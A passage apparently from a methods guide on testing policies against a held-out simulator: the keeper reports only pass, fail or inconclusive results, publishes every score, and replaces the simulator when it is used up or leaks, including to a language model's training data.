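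During the project, the keeper reports only whether the policy passed, failed or produced an inconclusive result, and afterwards publishes every score. Singh and colleagues similarly call for a ban on withdrawing scores, since a reader who sees only the winning policy's score can't tell how many policies lost.

A team whose policy fails will want to know why, but comparing the two simulators decision by decision reveals the held-out simulator's rules. The team must therefore either accept the failure without an explanation and keep the simulator held out, or inspect it and treat it as a training simulator from then on. Inspecting it is often worthwhile, because the team may discover a response that its own simulator lacks, but the team should have another held-out simulator ready first.

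The keeper should replace the simulator when any of these things happens:

- The team has used up its tests.
- Someone who works on the policy has read the code or seen detailed results.
- The code was public before the training of a language model that helps to design the policy.
- The simulator's builders have changed it in response to the policy's results.

The old held-out simulator can join the training set, but its replacement must then be independent enough of both that simulator and the original training simulator.
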